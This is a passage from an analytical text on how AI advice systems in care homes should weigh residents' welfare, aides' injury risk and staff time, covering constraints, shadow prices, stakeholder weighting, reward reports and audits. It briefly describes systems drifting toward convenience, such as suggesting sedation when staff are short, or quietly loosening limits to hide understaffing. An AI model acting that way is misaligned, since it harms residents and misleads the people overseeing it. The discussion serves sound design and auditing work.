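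Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use a form of strict priority to build a varied set of candidate systems. They put people's recorded preferences in random order and go through them one by one, keeping only the candidates that satisfy each preference, or all the remaining candidates if none does. They then repeat the process with a new order, so each preference gets a chance to come first. Someone still has to choose which candidate to use.

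Developers often combine the separate scores into one. *Learning to Assist* (2026) simulates one person physically helping another and scores each separately. It then trains the simulated caregiver on half its own score plus half the other person's. Whether this weighting is fair depends on the scales. If a resident's score ran from 0 to 1 and a worker's from 0 to 10, equal weights would make the worker's score count ten times as much over its full range.

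### Limits that the sum can't override

A constraint rules an option out before the system compares totals. For the bath, a developer could write:

choose the lowest total cost, provided that
- the risk of injury to an aide is at most 2%, and
- nobody is sedated without a medical need.

The shower fails because of its 5% risk of injury, and sedation fails because nobody has established that this woman needs the drug. That leaves the towel bath, whatever the value of w, even though it takes 20 more staff minutes than sedation. The bar on sedation works even if the developer forgot to include the drug's harm in the sum, but it depends on an honest answer about medical need from a prescriber who has examined her.

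Song and colleagues give some evidence that limits can work better than penalties. They tested a training method that treated safety as one score among several, so a caregiver could make up for a serious violation by completing the care task. Adding only their veto to that method cut the share of conversations with violations from 7.6% to 2.8%. The average score for quality of care fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72.

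Some violations remained because a veto during training only makes bad behaviour less likely. A vendor that wants to prevent unneeded sedation should also have ordinary software check each suggestion before it reaches the aide's phone.

A 2% limit treats a risk of 2.0% as acceptable and one of 2.1% as unacceptable, although nobody can measure risks that finely. A woman who has two washes a week has about 100 a year. Staff would expect one injury a year at a risk of 1% and two at a risk of 2%, so they could easily be unable to tell the two risks apart from a year of records. The system also has no reason to reduce a risk that is already below the limit unless the developer keeps injury in the sum as well.

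### When nothing qualifies

Without a second aide on the shift, the towel bath isn't available either, and no option meets the limits. Software that must always suggest something could hide this staff shortage by raising the injury limit to 5% and recommending the shower, or by lifting the ban on sedation and recommending the sedative.

When no option is acceptable because a second aide is missing, the system should report this rather than loosen its limits. The report should go to whoever can send another aide, and the provider should keep it. If the system loosened its limits in response to understaffing, the provider could weaken them by scheduling fewer people.

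The woman still needs to be cleaned after the system sends a message about staffing. The system can list what is possible in the meantime, such as borrowing an aide from the next unit, cleaning only what can't wait, or leaving the full wash until the afternoon. If she is lying in urine, the nurse in charge may decide to accept a higher risk than usual. The record should then show which limit the nurse set aside and why. In the COACH trial, the caregiver could also overrule the system if a resident's health or wellbeing was in danger.

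An empty list may mean that the home is short of staff, but if it keeps appearing on fully staffed days, the limits may be too strict or the developer may have left out a sensible option. People should then change the limits openly, after looking at more than one difficult morning.

### What a limit costs

A constraint implicitly sets how much staff time a resident's welfare is worth, even if nobody states a figure. Economists call this value a shadow price, the amount by which the best achievable result would improve if the limit were one unit looser. If V(c) is the lowest cost the home can achieve with a limit of c, the shadow price is −dV/dc, the rate at which that cost falls as c rises.

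The ban on sedation can't be partly relaxed, so the staff time it adds is the difference between having it and not having it. The quickest acceptable bath takes 35 staff minutes with the ban and 15 without it, so the ban adds 20 minutes per bath.

For the limit on injuries, suppose a home gives many washes like this one, never uses sedation, and applies the 2% limit to the average. Three-quarters of the washes must then be towel baths. Switching one wash from a shower to a towel bath takes 15 more minutes and cuts the risk of injury by four percentage points, so each point costs 3.75 minutes. Over 100 washes, one percentage point is one injury, and preventing it takes 375 minutes, or six and a quarter hours. Most managers would probably accept that price. (An average has a danger of its own, because the same aide might get all the showers.)

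A manager can also work out the shadow price of staff time. Fifteen more minutes allow a towel bath instead of a shower, which reduces the resident's distress by 4 points and the aide's injury risk by 4 percentage points. If the software reported this for every short-staffed shift, the manager could compare the harm to residents and aides with the wages saved.

A developer can use weights to set how many hours of staff time preventing an injury is worth. The number of injuries then depends on that choice. Alternatively, the developer can set a limit on the acceptable risk of injury and then find out how much staff time it takes to stay within it. In both cases, it is useful to calculate how many hours of work each safety rule takes to prevent one injury. If one rule takes six hours and another takes 600, the home could prevent more injuries by moving staff time from the second rule to the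 first.

But the staff time a limit requires isn't always a reason to loosen it. The bar on sedation requires 20 more minutes of staff time, which the provider should include in the rota. The provider isn't entitled to sedate the resident when staff are short of time.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Nobody could explain why finishing a wash should earn COACH 300 points rather than 280. The values of 6 for distress and 6 for drug harm are no easier to defend. A critic could reasonably say that such numbers present guesses as measurements, and that staff may trust a total of 11.75 more than a colleague's opinion.

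One reply is that the numbers often don't need to be precise. Suppose the people involved can agree only that the drug's harm is between 4 and 10 and that w is no higher than 0.1. The towel bath still wins at every combination, so more argument about the exact values wouldn't change the advice. Even in its worst case, with a harm of 4 and w at 0.1, it beats sedation by 6.5 to 7.5.

Judgments about particular cases can also narrow the range. If staff and relatives agree that this woman should have the towel bath, they imply that w is below 0.25, given the other figures. Suppose they also agree that a calmer resident should have the shower, because a towel bath would reduce his distress by only half a point and the 15 minutes would do more for other residents. That implies w is above about 0.033. This is a modest version of what Boger and colleagues planned to do with caregivers' criticism.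 It produces a range, and many different objectives would fit the same judgments.

The trade-off between staff time and a resident's distress exists even when it isn't expressed in numbers. An aide who chooses the shower because the unit is busy has also weighed one against the other, and nobody can check how.

The critic is still right that people may read too much into a total on a screen. A system could show "towel bath" when that option scores highest across the whole agreed range and "too close to call" when it doesn't. It could leave out the decimals but keep the full calculation for anyone who wants to check it.

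### Can these harms be compared at all?

A deeper objection is that some harms have no common scale, as Munby suggested when he considered a strained back and a missed swim. If so, there are no correct weights to find.

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to support the claim that two harms can be unequal without either being clearly worse. Suppose a nurse can't say whether a drowsy afternoon for a resident is worse than a 2% risk of injury to an aide. If the two were equally bad, cutting the risk to 1.9% should make the drowsy afternoon worse. But the nurse would probably still be unable to say which is worse, so the two weren't equal to begin with. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't represent this, because it always makes one option better or the two exactly equal.

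The home has to choose, since the woman will have some kind of wash or none, but this doesn't show that a common scale exists. If there isn't one, the home still needs a way to decide.

Many comparisons are clear even without a common scale. A broken jaw is worse than two minutes of extra work, and a week of sedation is worse than an awkward bath. A range of weights can reflect both clear and unclear cases. If one option is better at every weight that people find reasonable, the system can recommend it. If the better option changes within that range, the system should report this and leave the decision to people who know the resident. It would have to do this for the sedative before a weekly wash, where the better option depended on how much a drowsy afternoon counted.

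Someone who thinks that certain things should never be traded off can turn them into constraints. This works for acts, such as sedating a resident to punish her, because staff can always refrain from them. It doesn't work for risks, because every lift carries some chance of injury and a rule that allowed none would confine to bed every resident who can't stand. A limit on risk therefore has to be above zero, and whoever sets it has to weigh injuries to aides against residents getting out of bed, which is the kind of trade-off the constraint was meant to avoid.

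## Who should set the weights, and how can a drift towards convenience be found?

Somebody has to decide how much risk of injury an aide may run so that a resident can get out of bed, and everyone who might decide has something to gain or lose. Residents suffer most from bad advice, but many can't say what they would accept. Care workers know the residents and the job, and they benefit when the job gets easier. The provider pays the wages. The developer wants to keep the provider as a customer and may choose one default for several hundred homes. A regulator gains nothing when a shift is quiet, but it has never met the residents.

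Relatives may know best what a resident used to like, but each family speaks for one person. In *Moving beyond ‘safety’ versus ‘autonomy’*, Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues (2019) describe a resident in an English home who kept falling out of bed. The family wouldn't let staff push the bed against a wall, so the home put a pressure mat on each side. A care worker pointed out that the mats were expensive and that most residents would not get two.

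One reasonable approach is to give each group the most say over the harms it would suffer. Care workers' representatives would have to agree to any limit on workers' risk of injury. Residents, or people who speak for them, would have the main say on how much distress and drowsiness count. Regulators would set limits that nobody in the home could override, such as the American ban on sedation for convenience. The provider answers to inspectors, so it should be able to make the system more cautious, but it should not be able to raise the weight on staff time to lower its wage bill. It would still have a great deal of influence because it writes the rota.

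### What care workers have asked for

In May 2024, frontline care workers from England, Wales and Scotland met in Oxford to discuss AI. The Care Workers' Charity organised the meeting with the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and a representative of the Digital Care Hub. The workers' statement, the charity's *Careworkers’ guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI*, starts with their working conditions. They often go a full day without a break, employers often don't pay them for training time, and many have experienced sexual and verbal abuse at work. They also write that people often ignore their professional opinions, although they know the residents and clients they support.

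The workers expect AI to help them, but they set conditions. They want employers to set out when staff may use it, train staff properly and provide work devices. If staff follow the procedures and AI still causes harm, they want the employer to take full responsibility. They ask developers to involve care workers meaningfully, pay them fairly for their involvement and be open about a product's limits. They ask local authorities and policy makers not to treat AI as an answer to every problem, and to balance spending on it with better pay and training.

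The demand about responsibility also matters to residents. An aide who expects blame whenever she departs from the AI's advice may follow it even when she thinks it is wrong for the resident. But the statement doesn't cover how to weigh an aide's effort against a resident's comfort. It also doesn't include how many people took part, so we can't tell from it how widely other care workers share these views.

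In a later article, *Whose Data Is It Anyway?*, Gerlich, the charity's chief executive, warns that employers might use AI to monitor staff performance or judge the quality of care without understanding the work. Gerlich adds that badly designed tools could deepen inequalities for migrant care workers, and that AI could shift liability onto staff while leaving them less control.

### How staff, relatives and residents see monitoring

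Hall and colleagues interviewed 24 staff, nine relatives and three residents in the three English dementia homes where alarms had worn staff out. All of them thought monitoring was mainly for safety. One relative wanted cameras to keep staff "on their toes", and some staff tentatively agreed, reasoning that good workers have nothing to hide. The managers of one home disliked the idea of cameras, mainly because of residents' privacy. The researchers found little recognition of how monitoring might affect the workers themselves.

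The manager who had installed door sensors without telling the night staff argued that the sensors only made them do checks they already had to do. One night worker came to accept this but thought she should have been told beforehand. Suspicion also arose without secrecy at the other two homes. At one, some night staff believed managers were using the residents' location system to watch them, which senior staff denied. At the other, the manager herself first thought the owner was tracking her when he left her an activity tracker to test.

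Monitoring data can protect staff. When someone alleged that an alert had gone unanswered for 20 minutes, the deputy manager checked the log and found that staff had answered it within four minutes. But a care worker said that a previous employer had set time targets for answering alerts. If an alert sounded while staff were helping one resident, they would go to the other resident's room, switch it off and come back. The log would have shown a prompt response, although the first resident's care had been interrupted and the second was still waiting for help.

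Very few residents could give their views in an interview. Staff and relatives advised that most residents couldn't give informed written consent to the study, so the researchers asked someone close to each of them, usually a relative, whether the resident would object to taking part. The researchers also learned how each resident communicated and watched for distress whenever they met. One resident who could be interviewed suggested making the activity trackers bigger, having lost three, apparently by leaving them in clothes that went to the laundry.

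### Turning several groups' views into weights

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tested a way to build several groups' views into an algorithm. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations that serve people in need. Staff decided where each donation went, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The researchers attributed this to decisions that staff often made for convenience. Sharing the food more fairly could mean longer drives, so the charity had to weigh its workers' effort against the needs of the people it served, much as a care home does.

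The researchers took 23 participants through these steps, though only 15 completed them all:

1. Earlier interviews supplied eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the time since an organisation's last donation.
2. Each participant chose between 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, and software learned weights that fitted the choices.
3. Participants also wrote their own scoring rules.
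4. They saw where the learned weights and their own rules disagreed, and chose which to keep. Ten kept the learned weights and five their own rules.
5. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients. The software combined the rankings by Borda count and showed a staff member the top 12, with each group's average ranking. The staff member made the final choice.

Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Three staff members shared their group's votes and eight recipient organisations shared theirs, so each staff member's model counted about five times as much as each recipient organisation's.

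The researchers then ran the combined system on 1,760 past donations. *WeBuildAI* reports that the half of recipient organisations that received least would have got about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% under the staff's decisions. The median distance would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5, so the fairer allocation did not require longer drives. Because this was a simulation, no volunteer had to accept any of the trips.

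In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a citizens' committee set weights for different kinds of impact, and an algorithm combined these with individual votes to decide which projects to fund. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) names the WeBuildAI voting method as one way to govern systems that many people help to build. It also mentions giving more say to contributors who supply more. In a care home, that would favour the staff who enter the data over residents who can't.

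### What a care home could learn from the food charity

The way the researchers asked changed some people's answers. One employee favoured poorer areas when she wrote a scoring rule, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about the daily running of the service and gave more weight to travel time. She kept the weights learned from her comparisons because she thought they fitted the job better. An aide might similarly put a resident's comfort first in a quiet meeting and speed first during a shift. Her answer in the meeting wouldn't necessarily be better, since she might forget how much her back hurts by the eighth bath. A developer should ask her in both settings and discuss the difference with her.

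The charity's staff had also assumed that volunteers would care most about short drives. Some did, but others gave recipients' needs equal weight. A provider that sets a high weight on staff time for its aides' sake could be making the same mistake.

The researchers thought participants would have little chance to manipulate the system, because each person's model votes on many unpredictable decisions. But in a care home, the same woman needs a wash every week, so an aide or manager could much more easily predict what a false answer would achieve.

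The people who ate the food took no part. The charity had no contact details for them, and they knew little about how the deliveries worked, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Those staff and their clients both wanted the food to arrive, but care workers and residents sometimes want opposite things. If care workers cast the residents' votes as well as their own, dividing the votes between the two groups would achieve nothing.

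An independent advocate could speak for residents instead. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a study of a city's AI in which ombudsmen and civil society groups took part because they protect citizens from administrative harm. American nursing homes already have long-term care ombudsmen, who take up residents' complaints. An ombudsman gains nothing from shorter baths but may see a resident only a few times a year, so would need relatives and aides to help interpret the resident's behaviour, perhaps using a written "dictionary" like the one discussed in the East Sussex case.

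None of these people can know what number the resident would have chosen, but they can watch how she responds to a towel bath and to a shower, and record the difference before anyone argues about staff time. If the advocate and the aides still disagree about how distressed she was, the home should keep both estimates and test whether the AI's advice depends on which one it uses.

### What a published objective should record

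Other people need to be able to find the weights, whoever chooses them. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document in which designers explain what a learning system optimises and update the explanation after release. The document has six sections, covering basic details, the system's goals, the people and institutions the system affects, how it works, how the designers tested it and how they will maintain it. The researchers wrote examples for a chatbot, a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control.

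For an AI that advises on baths, some of the entries might look like this:

| Entry | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
| Measures in the reward | Resident's distress, harm from drugs, risk of injury, staff minutes |
| How these were scaled | How many hours of work count as much as one injury, who agreed to this and why |
| Measures kept out of the reward | Daytime sleep, activity, refusals |
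| Known failures | Fewer incidents because of sedation or missing reports |
| Recourse | How an aide, relative or advocate can challenge a suggestion |
| Reasons for an early review | A rise in daytime sleep, or a request from residents' representatives |
| Changelog | Each change to a weight or limit, with the reason for it |

If the developer leaves some measures out of the reward, reviewers can use them to check the system, because it has not learned to satisfy them. A system rewarded for low daytime sleep, for example, might learn to suggest waking people who need a nap.

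The changelog could reveal gradual drift. In the worked objective for the bath, suppose a vendor raises the weight on staff minutes from 0.017 to 0.05, then to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, each time because managers find the advice impractical. The towel bath ranks first until the last change, when sedation overtakes it. That change is no bigger than the one before, so it might not stand out by itself, but the changelog would show that the weight had risen almost eighteenfold in total.

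Gilbert and colleagues also suggest giving a named group the power to demand an audit. Without that power, a vendor could publish an unfair weight and keep using it. The report would contain less about a system that learned from staff ratings, because its reward model has no separate number for staff minutes. The report could still record who gave the ratings, on which shifts, and what question they answered.

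### What AI developers let a provider do

A vendor that builds on a general model must also work within the model developer's rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train Claude, sets out rules for operators, the businesses that build on Claude, and users, the people who talk to it. Operators can restrict what Claude does without giving a reason if a legitimate one is plausible, though they get less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm rises. They may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, point them to emergency help when a life is at risk, and never deceive them in ways that could cause real harm.

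A resident who talks to a companion built on Claude is a user. The provider could limit the conversation to music and meals, but it shouldn't have the companion tell her the nurse is busy when the nurse is free, just to reduce calls. If she said her chest hurt and she couldn't breathe, Claude should direct her to urgent help even if the provider had told it to discourage interruptions.

When an aide asks Claude how to wash the same resident, the aide is the user and the resident is a third party. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about third parties' wellbeing, and they say an operator's instructions can't justify significant harm to third parties. Claude should therefore not follow an instruction to recommend sedating anyone who resists a bath. But the protections that operators can't remove are mostly for users. Suppose the provider tells Claude not to suggest anything that needs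 a second aide. This might be legitimate, since there may be no second aide, and Claude might follow it. Claude should still be willing to tell the aide that there are options it can't discuss, but the resident would lose the towel bath without learning about the instruction.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it updated on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their products within them, and users direct the model within what developers allow. One of the Model Spec's five main values is care, which Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes as covering people affected by the AI's work. That would include a resident whom an aide asks about.

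In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi thinks the order of authority is fundamentally unchanged, but notes that users can now override a principle about controlling and communicating side effects. In a care home, the user may be a manager rearranging the washing schedule, while a resident suffers the side effect.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and to be able to question it. A resident can't do this if she doesn't know that an aide has asked a chatbot about her, so the provider would have to tell her, her family or her advocate.

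Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. OpenAI has published a set of tests to measure how well models follow its Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). A home would still need to test the product it bought, using the home's own instructions and its staff's requests. The general rules also don't specify how much weight to give ten minutes of an aide's time.

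### Setting the staff-effort term to zero

If the objective is a written formula, the vendor can run the same cases twice, once as normal and once with no weight on staff effort. Any suggestion that differs between the two runs depends on that weight. Gilbert and colleagues recommend that designers make this kind of comparison, changing part of a system's specification and looking at how its behaviour differs. Researchers have also tested other terms this way. Meta varied the weight on users' approval of its chatbot, and Song and colleagues removed the safety veto from their simulated caregiver.

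A suggestion may change only because staff effort was breaking a tie between two options that are equally good for the resident. That is an acceptable use of staff effort, not a sign of convenience. If 30 of 200 suggestions change and 25 of them were ties, reviewers should look at the other five and ask what the resident would have lost. The vendor must also keep the risk of injury and other residents' waiting in the sum, or the test will count injuries to aides as mere effort.

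This test can't detect a harm that the developer left out of the objective. If the objective in the worked example omitted the drug's harm, setting the weight on staff time to zero would change nothing, and the system would appear to pass.

A system trained on staff ratings may have no term for staff effort that testers could remove. They could instead describe the same resident to it twice, once with a hurried aide and once with an aide who has plenty of time. That would show whether the system responds to stated time pressure, but it would miss a preference for quick options that affected both answers equally.

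### Comparing full and short shifts

Some advice should depend on staffing, because a lone aide can't give a bath that takes two people. But a resident's medical need for a sedative doesn't depend on how many aides came to work, so if the system suggests sedatives more often when the home is short-staffed, someone should find out why.

Suppose it suggests one in 4% of bath requests on full shifts and 9% on short ones. With 100 requests of each kind, the difference could be due to chance, but with 500 of each, that would be very unlikely. A small home might need months to collect that many, but a vendor could combine records from all its customers.

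Understaffed shifts may also fall at weekends or at night, when residents behave differently. To separate these causes, testers can submit the same case and change only the number of staff. They should also look at real requests, because a hurried aide may leave out a detail, such as a sore arm, that would have led to better advice. Comparing real requests from different groups of staff could reveal a system that misbehaves with only some of them, as the model did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

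A home that is always short-staffed has no fully staffed shifts for comparison. It could use results from a better-staffed home, though the residents there may need less care.

### Watching sleep, activity and refusals

Reviewers can interpret a falling incident count more reliably when they can see what else changed. In the earlier example, a drug made a resident sleep through much of the day. Dividing her incidents by her waking hours would show that she was no calmer while awake.

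Homes and researchers already collect some of this information. Gozalo and colleagues recorded both antipsychotic use and aggression in their bathing study, and the Canadian homes with bed sensors had sleep scores. Staff can use such scores to argue for more medication, as one of those homes did. Reviewers should look at daytime and night-time sleep separately.

Activity can also drop because someone has an infection or worsening dementia, so a drop is a reason to examine the person rather than proof of sedation. Equipment errors can have the same effect, since a day with no recorded steps might mean that the tracker is in the laundry.

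Refusals are harder to interpret. If the records no longer show a woman pushing the sling away, she may trust the aides more, she may have given up, or staff may have stopped writing refusals down. An observer who knows her could watch a few transfers and compare what she does with the record. But a resident who is awake, active and too frightened to refuse could still look well on all these measures. Extra sensors also reduce residents' privacy, so the home should first use the records it already has.

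### Asking staff for their reasons

When an aide picks one suggestion over another, the system could ask her separately which is safer for her, which is quicker and which is better for the resident. Chatbot developers already collect separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Suppose that, in the earlier 60–40 split between sedation and the towel bath, aides gave speed as their only reason for 35 of the 60 ratings for sedation. If the developer sets those 35 aside, the towel bath leads by 40 to 25. But if aides learn that the developer ignores speed, and start to give safety as their reason for 20 of the 35, sedation leads again, by 45 to 40.

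Some of those 20 may be telling the truth, because a long bath can hurt an aide's back as well as take up her time. Reviewers could compare the answers with injury records, though these miss many injuries. They could also ask each aide what she fears. A colleague beside her may help if she fears being hit by the resident, and she may need a bed that goes higher if she fears back pain.

Aides' answers about speed are useful even if the developer keeps them out of the reward. When most aides on a unit choose the quicker option because another resident is waiting, that is evidence the unit needs more people. Aides will give that answer less often if their manager can use it against them. According to the training manual for the location system in Hall and colleagues' study, disciplining staff with the data would "undermine the value of the technology". A home could have someone outside the aides'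 line of management collect the answers and report only totals for each unit.
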